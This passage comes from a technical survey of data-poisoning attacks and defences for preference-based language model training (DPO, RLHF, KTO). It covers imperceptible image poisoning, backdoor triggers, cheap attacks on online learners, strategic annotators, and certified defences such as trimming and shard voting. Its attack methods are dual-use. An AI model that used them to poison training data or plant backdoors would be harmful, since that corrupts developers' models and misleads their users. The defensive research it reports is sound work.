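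*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) offers some evidence from neural reward models trained on HH-RLHF with randomly swapped labels. Swapping 10% of the labels reduced accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who monitored accuracy alone would probably not notice. For DeBERTa, a small language model, the average margin fell by half when about 16% of the labels were wrong. For Gemma-2-2B, this took about 33%. If the networks simply averaged the labels of similar comparisons, 25% or less should have been enough to halve the margin. DeBERTa's result fits this account, while Gemma was somewhat less affected by the errors.

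*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) corrects the DPO loss for random flips, as rDPO does, but allows the chance of an error to vary between comparisons. The developer must first learn how likely each label is to be wrong. The proof that this can be done quickly assumes that the initial reward model or policy already reflects the true preferences. A developer whose only data come from a poisoned source may not have such a model or policy.

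### A guarantee for one training step

*DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) proves results about an attack on vision-language models trained with DPO. These are neural networks that answer questions about images. The attacker adds comparisons with sensible answers and correct labels, but alters the images too slightly for people to notice. In one task, the poisoned comparisons show blue cars, and the labels correctly rank the answer "blue" above "red". After training, the model calls red cars blue.

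The attacker knows the model's initial parameters. Let $T(\theta)$ be the average gap between the model's scores for the correct answer and the attacker's answer on a set of target images, where the score is the log-probability adjusted for length. The attacker wants $T$ to become negative. For each poisoned comparison, let $b_i$ be the gradient of the winning answer's log-probability minus that of the losing answer. One DPO step moves the parameters in the direction of $b_i$, so the comparison's score is

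$$\psi_i=-\beta\,\sigma(-m_i)\,\nabla T(\theta)\cdot b_i,$$

where $m_i$ is now the DPO margin. A high score means that training on this comparison should reduce $T$. The attacker adjusts the pixels to align the gradients and then keeps the comparisons with the highest scores.

Theorem 1 concerns the poisoned comparisons' contribution to one training step. If $\eta$ is the step size, $\rho$ the ratio of poisoned to clean comparisons and $\bar\psi$ the average score, then

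$$T(\theta')-T(\theta)\ \le\ -\eta\,\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\,\bar\psi+\frac{L}{2}\,\|\theta'-\theta\|^2 .$$

The first term is a first-order (linear) prediction. The second is the most that curvature can add to it, where $L$ bounds how quickly the gradient of $T$ changes. For a small enough step, the first term dominates, so the comparisons with the highest scores are the best choice.

Theorem 2 extends the guarantee to $H$ steps. The predicted reduction in $T$ grows in proportion to $H$, but the allowance for error grows roughly as $H^2$. The guarantee therefore gets stronger at first, then weaker, and after enough steps it no longer ensures any reduction, even if the attack keeps working. How many steps this takes depends on how smooth the network's loss is, and Jian and Yang don't report values for the constants involved. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent on the whole dataset.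 Their experiments used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step, and trained small added matrices instead of all the weights.

Even where Theorem 2 applies, it covers only the average preference on the images used to design the attack, not what the model will write about new images. Both theorems give conditions under which an attack makes progress, so neither shows the minimum amount of poison an attacker needs.

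Jian and Yang added poisoned comparisons to 12,283 clean ones and tested Qwen3-VL-2B on 200 new images per task. With 2% poison, or about 246 comparisons, the model identified Donald Trump as Joe Biden in 79.8% of images and called red traffic lights green in 98.0%. With 5% poison, it called red cars blue in 66.5%. Random pixel changes had a success rate of at most 2.5%. Comparisons with unaltered target images and false labels worked about as well as the altered images, with success rates of 83.8%, 98.5% and 64.0% respectively. Because this attacker's labels are all correct, limiting the number of false labels gives a developer no protection.

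Most of the success came from altering the images. When Jian and Yang chose among the altered comparisons at random instead of by score, success fell by only 6 to 7 points. Still, the scores closely predicted the reduction in $T$ after one step of plain gradient descent. Over three passes of ordinary training, the comparisons with the highest scores also reduced $T$ the most, so the first-order calculation remained useful well beyond the single step that Theorem 1 covers.

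The attack depends on knowing the victim's model. When Jian and Yang used images they had designed for Qwen3-VL-2B to poison three other models, the success rate ranged from 12.5% to 59%, compared with at most 0.5% when the same comparisons had unaltered images.

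## What changes when feedback keeps arriving or annotators have their own aims?

The results so far concern a dataset that the developer collects once. Developers can also train in rounds, where people rate the current model's answers, the developer trains on the ratings, and the new model writes the next answers. In this online setting, the model partly determines which answers people compare. If early false labels train it to rank answer A below answer B, it writes A less often, and people get fewer chances to correct the mistake. With a fixed dataset, the attacker has to outweigh the honest comparisons that contradict the false labels, but in online training the developer may never collect those comparisons.

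The attacker can also watch the learner and adapt. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares attacks that falsify numerical rewards in tasks with 3 to 12 states. The cost of adaptive attacks grew in proportion to the number of states, while the cost of the best non-adaptive attack grew exponentially.

### Why exploitation makes attacks cheap

A good online learner mostly chooses whatever currently looks best and only occasionally tries the alternatives. In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020), the attacker exploits this by making the feedback look as if it came from a world in which the target policy is best. The attacker only has to falsify feedback when the learner departs from that policy, which happens less and less often.

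The usual measure of an online learner's performance is its regret, the total reward it has lost by not always making the best choice. A good learner's regret grows roughly as $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds. Suppose the falsified labels make A look worse than B by 0.5. If the regret measured with these labels is at most $\sqrt T$, the learner picks A at most $2\sqrt T$ times. That is at most 2,000 times in a million rounds and 20,000 times in a hundred million, so the share of rounds the attacker has to falsify falls from 0.2% to 0.02%. For most targets on a fixed dataset, by contrast, the number of labels the attacker has to flip grows in proportion to the size of the dataset.

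*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proves a general version for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks an option and sees a reward. If the learner's average regret tends to zero, an attacker can make it choose the target in all but a vanishing share of the $T$ rounds, at a total cost that grows more slowly than $T$. The paper also proves a matching lower bound on the cost for attackers who don't know which algorithm the learner uses.

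*Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, by Yang, Lyu and colleagues, extends the argument to comparisons. (It is separate from the two DPO papers by Yang, Xu and Lai.) The attack targets an existing method called Preference-to-Reward, which compares each new answer with a fixed reference answer $m$ times, converts the win rate into a numerical reward, and passes that to an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. The method stops asking for labels once all the reward functions that fit the data roughly agree about an answer. The attacker leaves the labels unchanged for answers the target policy would give. For every other answer, they replace the labels with random ones drawn as if its reward were zero.

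Their bound on the number of falsified labels doesn't contain the number of rounds. It grows with the square of the complexity of the reward model and the inverse square of the accuracy the learner wants. But it amounts to a count of all the comparisons the learner requests, so it would hold even for an attacker who falsified every one. The evidence that the attacker can leave most of the feedback alone comes from a simulation on an 11 by 11 grid. The best move was right, with an average reward of 0.8, and the attacker wanted the learner to move down, which earned 0.2. The learner switched to moving down, and the number of attacked trajectories grew more slowly than the total. (A trajectory is a sequence of moves, here just one, and plays the role of an answer.)

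The theorem on how close the learner comes to the target policy is too strong as stated. For one step, it bounds the difference in total probability by $\varepsilon$ for any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best falsified reward. In the grid, a learner that moves down only half the time loses 0.1 of falsified reward, which satisfies the condition with the paper's $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, but it differs from the target by 0.5. The correct bound is $\varepsilon$ divided by the smallest true reward that the target policy can earn, so this attack works poorly when that reward is close to zero. An attacker could probably avoid this problem by also raising the target's labels.

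A more important limitation is that the attacker must be able to intercept any label. Someone who has broken into the labelling system could do this, but a contractor who supplies a random 1% of the labels could not, because 99% of the labels on answer A would still be honest.

### A defence that repeats the question

Yang, Lyu and colleagues also offer a defence against an attacker who can flip at most $K$ of the $m$ labels on any one trajectory. It raises each observed win rate slightly, by more when the rate is low, so that the learner doesn't abandon an answer because of a few false losses. They prove that the learner still finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the true best, with high probability, if $m$ is large enough. The condition on $m$ implies that

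$$\frac{K}{m}\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_0}{32\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ measures the complexity of the reward model, $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the Bradley-Terry curve over the possible reward differences, and $\varepsilon_0$ is half the error in the rewards that the reinforcement-learning algorithm can tolerate.

In the grid, where $d$ is 605, $\gamma$ is 0.196 and $\varepsilon_0$ is 0.0025, this lets the attacker flip only about one label in 1.6 million. The paper's formulas give about 8 trillion comparisons for each queried trajectory, of which the attacker controls 5 million. Under these conditions the defended learner chose the best move in 97.72% of 25 million trajectories, the same percentage as an undefended learner that nobody attacked. But the correction here raises each win rate by less than a millionth, so repeating the comparisons probably accounts for most of the defended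 learner's accuracy. No developer could pay for that many comparisons, and asking the same annotator the same question again wouldn't produce independent labels.

### The total cost of K false labels

Most of the later theory drops the repeated questions and limits the total number of false labels. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, study a learner that receives a prompt in each round, picks two answers and sees one label. The adversary sees the two answers and the honest label before deciding whether to flip it, and can do so at most $K$ times in $T$ rounds. (The paper writes $C$ for the budget and $\kappa$ for $\gamma$.) The regret adds up the shortfalls of both answers. With linear rewards and $d$ features, their algorithm guarantees

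$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d\sqrt T}{\gamma}+\frac{dK}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. They also prove that no algorithm can do better in general, apart from those hidden factors.

A small version of the lower-bound example shows why each false label adds a loss proportional to $d$. Suppose a prompt has ten possible answers. One is better than the rest by ¼ and wins 75% of its comparisons, and the other nine are equally good. The adversary knows which is best and replaces the label with a coin toss in the first 20 comparisons that involve it. After 50 rounds the learner has picked 100 answers, counting two per round, so at most five of the ten can have appeared 20 times. If the best answer is not one of those, every label so far has been a coin toss and the learner has no information about which answer is best. It has picked the best answer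 at most 19 times and lost ¼ on each of at least 81 other picks, for a total loss of just over 20. With 1,000 answers and the same 20 false labels, the loss after 5,000 rounds is about 2,500. The loss grows with the number of answers because the learner has to test every answer that might be best, while the adversary only has to corrupt comparisons involving the one that is.

Averaged over $T$ rounds, the corruption term is proportional to $dK/T = d\alpha$, the same form as Zhang and colleagues' lower bound for fixed datasets. Letting the learner choose its comparisons therefore doesn't remove the dependence on the number of features.

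The algorithm gives less weight to comparisons about unfamiliar answers. An ordinary learner learns the most from these comparisons, so false labels on them do the most damage. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) describes the danger for numerical rewards. An adversary can wait until the learner tries an option it picks with small probability $p$, and each unit of corruption then shifts the learner's estimate by $1/p$. Di and colleagues cap each label's influence in proportion to $\sqrt d/K$, so that $K$ false labels together do about as much damage as the ordinary noise in honest ones. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) shows that some such weighting is necessary, because a standard learner that trusts all feedback equally can have higher regret than it needs to.

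To set the cap, the learner has to assume a value of $K$ in advance. If the true number is higher, the guarantee no longer holds. Assuming a $K$ of about $\sqrt T$ adds little to the regret bound, because the corruption term is then no larger than the clean one. For a million rounds, this covers 1,000 false labels, or 0.1%. Di and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a learner can't have near-optimal regret on clean data and also withstand much more corruption than this. The attacks described above, which need few false labels, suggest why. A learner with regret of about $\sqrt T$ tries the alternatives only about $\sqrt T$ times, so an attacker with that many false labels can falsify nearly everything it learns about them. To resist a stronger attacker, the learner must keep trying answers that look bad, which increases its regret even if nobody attacks.

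The proof that the bound is optimal replaces the Bradley-Terry curve with a straight line, so it doesn't settle whether the factor $1/\gamma$ is necessary for ordinary preference models. For the Bradley-Terry curve, Di and colleagues found a second algorithm whose clean regret no longer grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. The corruption term still grows exponentially, because the adversary can wait for clear-cut comparisons, where the curve is flattest.

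None of this gives a useful number for a large language model. With 4,096 features, and feature and weight vectors of length at most 1, the term $d\sqrt T/\gamma$ falls below the largest possible regret only after about 95 million rounds, even if we ignore the hidden factors and assume that nobody attacks.

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) extends the weighting method to developers who care more about the worst outcomes than the average. If the developer judges a policy by its worst 20% of outcomes, the corruption term in the bound becomes 5 times as large, while the main clean term grows only by a factor of about 2.2. An error that affects only those outcomes counts in full because it is no longer averaged with the other 80%. In simulations with 6,000 rounds and 20 flips, the weighted method had a regret of about 2,600 to 2,700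 under four kinds of attack, and an unweighted method with a similar allowance for corruption had about twice that. A method with no allowance for corruption sometimes had lower regret than the robust methods, but its uncertainty estimates became wrong.

### Ratings from ordinary users

The most direct evidence on user feedback comes from the coin-toss attack by Hillel and colleagues. They mostly trained Zephyr-7B with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. After training on 2,000 ratings, 10% of them malicious, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in up to 65% of two-option questions, compared with 5% before. Its score on a general knowledge test did not meaningfully decline, so a developer who relied on such tests would have missed the attack.

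In open-ended answers, the model wrote insecure code in 60% of programming tasks. It didn't repeat the invented facts or false financial news, even when 40% of 5,000 ratings were malicious, but it repeated them in 16% of answers when half of 10,000 ratings were malicious. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen something the model already tends to do than to replace what it knows.

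They also tried DPO and describe the effect as comparable, but their figures are much lower, at 11% on the two-option questions (relative to the untrained model) and 5% of open-ended answers. This fits the earlier finding that a model trained with DPO can learn a preference without acting on it.

In the test with false financial news, the number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share. With 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, up from 34% with none. Souly and colleagues had left open whether their similar finding extends to human feedback, and this result is some evidence that it does, at least for ratings and two-option questions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary feedback has little to do with the attacker's topic and so doesn't counteract the malicious ratings. The linear theory predicts the same for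 targets on rare prompts.

These experiments used simulated ratings and a single round of training. They don't show whether the effect would build up over several rounds as the poisoned model produced more of the answers the attacker wanted to reward, or whether honest users would notice those answers and vote them down.

Developers have fewer ways to check users than to check paid annotators. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers are infeasible for anonymous users. It proposes filtering and weighting their labels using comparisons between models of different quality. This should catch careless users, but someone who votes honestly on everything except one topic might well pass.

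### Annotators who want a different policy

An annotator who doesn't want to damage the model may still misreport their preferences to pull it towards their own taste. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies $k$ labellers, each with their own linear reward. The developer wants the policy with the highest average reward across the labellers. A training method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting.

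Their simplest example has two features and two possible answers, $a=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $b=(\tfrac34,0)$. Anna cares only about the first feature and Ben only about the second, each with a weight of 1. If both label honestly, $a$ has a total reward of 1 and $b$ has ¾, so a method that estimates each person's reward and adds them up chooses $a$, and Anna receives ½. If she labels as though she also disliked the second feature, with weights $(1,-1)$, the estimated total for $a$ falls to ½ while $b$ stays at ¾. The method then chooses $b$, so Anna receives ¾ and Ben receives nothing.

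Anna prefers $b$ to $a$ and would honestly choose it in 56% of comparisons, so she only has to exaggerate her preference by raising this to 68%. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) supports the view that exaggeration is the problem. If labellers always choose the answer they prefer, they can lie about which answer is better but not about how much better it is. As labellers approach this limit, RLHF approaches a voting rule that gives nobody a reason to lie.

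One labeller can do far more harm than Anna. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic labeller can destroy almost all of the achievable reward under a method that adds up individual rewards. For example, ten labellers might each mildly prefer $a$, by 0.5, while an eleventh wants $b$ despite gaining almost nothing from it. If the eleventh chooses $b$ in 99.4% of comparisons, this looks like a preference of 5.1, which outweighs the other ten's combined preference of 5.

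The harm depends on how the method combines the labels. If the developer instead pools all eleven people's labels and fits one reward, as ordinary RLHF does, $a$ still wins 57% of the comparisons and the manipulation fails. Pooling limits each person's influence to their share of the labels, so a lying annotator is again an attacker with an alpha of 1/11. However, the survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites a proof that annotators with differing preferences can still gain by misreporting them when RLHF merges their labels into one reward.

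Completely removing the incentive to lie can greatly reduce the reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with $k$ labellers achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average reward, however much data it has. The proof builds on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. If a deterministic voting rule can produce three or more outcomes and never rewards lying, it must always pick the same voter's favourite. Suppose ten labellers vote and the rule follows the first. The first labeller's favourite answer is worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, while a second answer is worth almost 1 to all ten. The rule picks the first labeller's favourite, for a total of 1 instead of nearly 10. The limit also applies to methods that pick answers at random.

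Some researchers therefore aim only to limit the gain from lying. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a method that caps a group's gain from manipulation at a level that depends on its true share of the population. Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate a reward function for each labeller and take the median weight on each feature, with a pessimistic allowance for uncertainty. If three people's weights on a feature are 1, 0.5 and −2, the median is 0.5, and the third person can't change it by claiming −200. They prove that if each labeller's comparisons cover every direction in feature space, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks as $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of comparisons per labeller.

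They avoid the impossibility result by assuming that a policy can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. This assumption fails for Anna and Ben's two answers, because no mixture of them scores ¾ on the first feature and ½ on the second. Real answers have similar trade-offs, since a reply can't be both very short and very thorough, for example.

They also claim that the method converges to the best policy as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow, but the proof relies on the median weight approaching the average weight, which can fail unless opinions are spread symmetrically. If 60% of people give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it −2, the median is 1 and the average is −0.2, no matter how many people the developer asks. The method would then promote a feature that does more harm than good.

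Even when opinions are symmetric, the bound on the lost reward is proportional to $\sqrt{d/k}+k\sqrt{d/n}$, ignoring coverage and logarithmic factors. With 4,096 features, the first term falls below 1 only when there are more than 4,096 labellers. With 5,000 labellers, each would have to label about 100 billion comparisons to bring the second term below 1.

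## Which defences come with a proof, and what does the proof cover?

Several of the methods described so far have guarantees, but they are too weak to use for a model with thousands of features. Two practical defences for a fixed dataset also come with proofs. Trimming removes the comparisons whose labels would do the most damage if they were false, and its proof bounds how far an attacker can push the training gradient. Voting trains separate models on separate parts of the data, and its proof covers the text that the models produce together. This proof holds for real neural networks, but only against a few poisoned comparisons.

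### Removing the comparisons that could do the most damage

In log-linear DPO, flipping the label of comparison $i$ shifts the gradient by a vector of length

$$s_i=\beta\|v_i\|$$

at every stage of training. In their paper on robust DPO, Yang and colleagues use this length as a score. Their first method, Trim-K, deletes the $K$ comparisons with the highest scores and runs ordinary DPO on the rest. It makes no attempt to work out which labels are false. Reversing a label turns $v_i$ round without changing its length, so an attacker who can only flip labels has no influence over which comparisons the developer deletes.

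In the earlier example with length differences of 1, 1, 1 and 3, a single flip of the last label cancelled the preference for longer answers. If the developer deletes that comparison, the attacker has to flip one of the other three. After that flip, the trained model still prefers the longer answer 67% of the time when the lengths differ by one unit.

The highest-scoring comparisons are also the ones whose answers differ most, so deleting them can lose a lot of information. Soft-Trim-K keeps them at a reduced weight. The comparison with rank $r$, for $r\le K$, gets the weight $e^{-(K+1-r)/h}$, where $h$ sets how gradually the weight rises with rank. In the main tests, $K$ was 48,000 and $h$ was 20,000, so the top comparison kept 9% of its weight, the 48,000th kept nearly all of it, and the average over these 48,000 was 38%.

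Let $\delta$ be the highest score among the comparisons that Trim-K keeps. Theorem 3.1 states that the gradient on the trimmed, poisoned data differs from the gradient on the full clean data by at most

$$\underbrace{\frac{K\delta+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N}}_{\text{clean bias}}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac{K\delta}{N-K}}_{\text{surviving attack}},$$

where $s_{(1)},\dots,s_{(K)}$ are the scores of the deleted comparisons. The clean bias is the error from discarding data, which arises even if nobody attacks. The surviving attack consists of flips among the comparisons that remain, each of which shifts the summed gradient by at most $\delta$. The bound covers every set of up to $K$ flips, including those of an attacker who knows about the defence and flips the labels just below the cut.

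Without any defence, however, $K$ flips can shift the average gradient by at most $\sum s_{(j)}/N$, and this sum is already part of the clean bias. The guaranteed limit is therefore always higher with trimming than without it, so the theorem is no reason to prefer trimming to doing nothing. In the four-comparison example with $K=1$, the limit is 1.33 with trimming and 0.75 without. Trimming can still help in practice, because the bound on the clean bias assumes that the deleted comparisons all push in one direction and the rest in the opposite one.

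Trimming helps least when the scores are nearly equal. If every score is $s$, the limit is $Ks/N$ without a defence and, for small $K$, about three times that with Trim-K. The developer then deletes $K$ arbitrary comparisons, and the attacker can still flip $K$ of the others at full strength. Scores could be close to equal in a high-dimensional model, because feature vectors of the same length that point in unrelated directions all differ from each other by about the same amount.

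The simplified bound for Soft-Trim-K barely accounts for the lower weights, because it uses the largest weight in the group for every downweighted comparison, which is 99.995% with the settings above. A developer can directly compute a tighter bound by adding up the $K$ largest weighted scores.

### From the gradient to the policy

How far a gradient error moves the policy depends, as before, on the curvature of the loss. Yang and colleagues assume that training stays within a distance $R$ of the reference parameters, where the curvature is at least $\mu$. If the gradient error is at most $\Delta$, the poisoned parameters stay within $\Delta/\mu$ of those of a clean run at the same step, and the KL divergence between the two policies is at most $\tfrac12(\Delta/\mu)^2$.

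The bound is weak because $\mu$, the curvature that the proof can rely on, shrinks with more features or a wider range of rewards, as in Zhou and colleagues' guarantee. In the main tests, with 384 features and 30% of labels flipped, the bound on the parameter distance is at least about $1{,}760R$ if training uses all the feature directions. The theorem already assumes that both points lie within $R$ of the reference, which puts them at most $2R$ apart, so the bound adds nothing in this case.

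By the same calculation, the closed-form bound can improve on $2R$ only if $K/N$ is below about $0.15/d$. That limit is 62 flips among the 160,000 comparisons in the tests, or nine in a dataset the size of Olmo 3's if there are 4,096 features.

A developer can increase the curvature by adding the usual penalty for departing from the reference parameters, with strength $\lambda$. The denominator of the distance bound becomes $\mu+\lambda$, but the penalty also pulls the policy away from the unpenalised clean policy, which adds at most $\lambda R$ to the numerator. If $\lambda$ is much larger than $\mu$, the bound can't fall much below $R$.

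### Tests with 30% of the labels flipped

Yang and colleagues tested the methods on the same 160,000 Stanford Human Preferences comparisons used in the large greedy attack described earlier. Each attack flipped 30% of the labels, a rate they describe as a stress test rather than an estimate of real attacks. The table gives the average KL divergence from the policy that ordinary DPO learns from clean data, computed over 100 candidate answers to each of 5,000 new prompts. A lower divergence is better, but it doesn't measure the quality of the answers. In the column without an attack, the developer knows that $K$ is zero.

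| Method | No attack | Random flips | Highest-scoring labels flipped | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
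| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K did best when the attacker flipped the highest-scoring labels, reducing the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018, because it deletes exactly those comparisons. No flips survived, but an attacker who knew about the defence would choose other labels. The remaining 0.018 comes from discarding 30% of the data, and Trim-K produced the same figure when the data were clean and the developer wrongly assumed a $K$ of 48,000. Soft-Trim-K reduced the divergence only to 0.064 because it kept some weight on the false labels, but its divergence on clean data was 0.007, lower than Trim-K's.

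The targeted attack, the greedy one, was designed to push the policy in the opposite direction from clean training. Against it, both methods did worse than ordinary DPO unless they also had a penalty. Trim-K deleted 20,232 false labels and 27,768 true ones, leaving 27,768 false labels. About 35,000 comparisons have no effect on training because both answers have identical features, probably because long prompts leave no room for the answers within the 256-token limit. Among the other comparisons, trimming reduced the share of false labels only from 38% to 36%.

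The penalty accounts for most of the improvement in the penalised versions. By itself it reduced the divergence from 0.289 to 0.1296. Adding Trim-K lowered this to 0.1176, and adding Soft-Trim-K instead lowered it to 0.1232. The scores also contribute something, since deleting the same number of comparisons at random gave a divergence 0.009 higher than Trim-K did. On clean data and under random flips, however, random deletion did slightly better than deletion by score.

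WDPO, an existing method designed for preferences that differ between populations, did better than either against the targeted attack. In this setting, it also works by penalising distance from the reference parameters. Its divergence was about 0.1 in every test, including the one without an attack, which suggests that it resists poisoning by learning less from all data, poisoned or not. rDPO, which corrects for random flips, was the best method against random flips but the worst against the targeted attack.

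### Smaller attacks and an unknown budget

Attacks on 30% of the labels are the most favourable case for the penalised methods. In further tests with 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets, a targeted attack on 5% of the labels moved ordinary DPO by 0.010 to 0.015 on a simpler version of the measure. The same attack moved every penalised method at least twice as far, by 0.023 to 0.039. The penalised versions of trimming beat ordinary DPO on all three datasets only when the attacker flipped at least 20% of the labels. A developer who expects 1% of labels to be false would probably do more harm than good by using these settings.

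The developer also has to choose $K$ without knowing how many labels are false. If $K$ is too low, the guarantee doesn't apply, and if it is too high, the developer discards more honest data than necessary. Yang and colleagues kept the attack at 20% of the labels and varied the assumed $K$ from zero to 32% of the data. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the divergence of unpenalised Trim-K rose from 0.082 to 0.110 as $K$ increased, while that of the penalised version stayed between 0.063 and 0.064.

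They then chose $K$ by comparing each trained policy with the clean one on held-out prompts. For unpenalised Trim-K, this selected $K = 0$, which means no trimming, in eight of nine runs. Across all the methods, only 15 of the 36 selected values were at least the true number of flips, so the guarantee didn't cover the other 21. A real developer couldn't choose $K$ this way, because it requires a policy trained on clean data.

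The proofs don't extend to neural policies, where the effect of flipping a label changes during training. In a small test, the researchers put a network with eight hidden units on top of fixed features and flipped 30% of the labels. As before, Trim-K raised the divergence without a penalty, from 0.213 to 0.297, and lowered it with one, from 0.141 to 0.115. Recomputing the scores every 500 steps lowered the last figure to 0.106. This network is far smaller than a language model, and its features never change.

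### Letting separately trained models vote

Partition aggregation, a voting method from image classification, needs no assumptions about features, curvature or how people choose between answers. The developer splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and outputs the models' most common choice.

Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of an answer, and 15 choose "Sorry" while 5 choose "Sure". Each comparison belongs to one shard, and each shard trains only one model, so one poisoned comparison can change at most one vote. Four changed votes leave "Sorry" ahead by 11 to 9. Five produce a tie, and six make "Sure" the winner. In general, $k$ poisoned comparisons can't change the result if the winner leads by at least $2k+1$ votes.

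The developer can use this argument even if the data is already poisoned. If the vote is 15 to 5 and at most four comparisons are poisoned, the clean dataset is at most four changes away from the observed one, so it would have produced the same winner. The argument covers added and deleted comparisons as well as false labels, provided that each comparison's shard depends only on that comparison's text. The developer must also fix the random choices in training and sampling, since otherwise the vote of a model trained on an untouched shard could change. All the models must start from a clean base model, because a backdoor planted during an earlier stage of training would be present in every shard's model.

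Generated text is harder to protect than a single choice, because each token influences the ones that follow. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, have all the models vote on each token and then continue from the winner. If the winner leads by at least $2k+1$ votes at each of the first ten positions, $k$ poisoned comparisons can't change any of those ten tokens, a property Ghitu and Wicker call stability. This holds because the first token stays the same, so the models vote on the second in the same context, and the same reasoning applies to each later token.

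Stability is stricter than most developers need, since an attacker who changes "Sure" to "Certainly" has done no harm. Ghitu and Wicker therefore define a weaker property, validity, which requires only that the attacker can't make the models produce one specified harmful text. Suppose the top three tokens have 12, 6 and 2 votes, and the attacker wants a token that has none. Changing three votes can tie the top two tokens, but the attacker has to change seven for their own token to win outright, with 7 votes against 6 and 5.

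Ghitu and Wicker's formula for this number is wrong. It returns the number of votes that the attacker's token ends up with, which equals the number of changed votes only if the token started with none. If 12 models vote for one token and 8 for the attacker's, the formula gives 10, although three changes are enough. If the experiments used the formula as printed, some of the validity results below are too high.

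### Certified lengths for DPO

Ghitu and Wicker trained three models of 1 to 4 billion parameters with DPO on HH-RLHF, using 20 shards. They tested budgets of one to nine changes. Nine is the most that even a unanimous vote of 20 models can withstand, and it is about 0.006% of the dataset's 160,800 comparisons. The table shows the average number of tokens that the certificates cover. In the run-off variant, every model also votes between the two leading tokens, so that votes for less popular tokens aren't wasted.

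| Model | Poisoned comparisons | Stability, plain vote | Stability, run-off | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 1 | 6.1 | 8.1 | 20.8 |
| OLMo-1B | 9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 9.2 |
| Gemma2-2B | 1 | 5.8 | 8.3 | 20.5 |
| Gemma2-2B | 9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 8.2 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 1 | 6.3 | 8.0 | 25.4 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 9 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 8.6 |

With a plain vote, a single poisoned comparison could in the worst case change an answer after about six tokens (four or five English words). With nine poisoned comparisons, the certificate usually doesn't cover even the first token. For Gemma2-2B, it covered the first token on only 10% of prompts. The first few tokens are especially important because many attacks on safety training work by replacing the start of a refusal with the start of a compliant answer.

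The validity figures look better, but each certificate covers only one exact wording of a harmful answer. For each prompt, Ghitu and Wicker used the less safe of the two answers in HH-RLHF as the harmful text. They made the test harder for the defence by giving the models the beginning of that text and checking whether an attacker could make them continue it. A certificate that rules out "mix bleach with ammonia" still allows "combine ammonia and bleach", which would serve most attackers just as well.

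A collective version of the certificate keeps the validity length above 21 tokens even with nine poisoned comparisons. It covers 100 prompts together and limits how many the attacker can affect at once. The limit is lower than the individual certificates imply because the shards worth attacking differ from prompt to prompt. This helps against an attacker who wants to change many answers or sustain a lie over a whole conversation. It doesn't protect any particular prompt, so only the individual certificate limits an attacker who cares about one question. The optimisation problem printed in the paper reverses a condition, letting the attacker use only the shards that already vote for the harmful token, but the accompanying proof describes the condition correctly.

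Voting also did well against a real attack far larger than the certificates cover. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the comparisons with the trigger attack of Fu and colleagues. In the worst case, the trigger raised mentions of Tesla by 49 percentage points in a single model and by 6 points in the ensemble. Voting may not explain the whole difference, because each shard model trained for 250 steps and the single model for 5,000, so the shard models may have learned less of everything, including the backdoor. Ghitu and Wicker don't report whether the ensemble's answers were as good as the single model's.

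How far voting helps against larger attacks depends on whether an attack needs a certain number of poisoned comparisons or a certain share of the data, which experiments on preference data haven't settled. If the data is split into 20 shards, each shard has about a twentieth of the poisoned comparisons, but the poisoned share stays roughly the same. If the number matters, as it does in supervised fine-tuning, each shard may have too few for the attack to work. But if the share matters, every shard model can learn the backdoor, and they will all vote for it.

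### The price of more shards

The developer needs more shards to withstand more poisoned comparisons. The certified share of the data can't exceed one half divided by the number of comparisons per shard, because even a unanimous vote fails once half the shards are poisoned. Protecting HH-RLHF against an attacker who controls 0.5% of the comparisons would take at least 1,609 shards of about 100 comparisons each. Protecting a dataset the size of Olmo 3's against an attacker who controls 1% would take 5,201 shards of 50.

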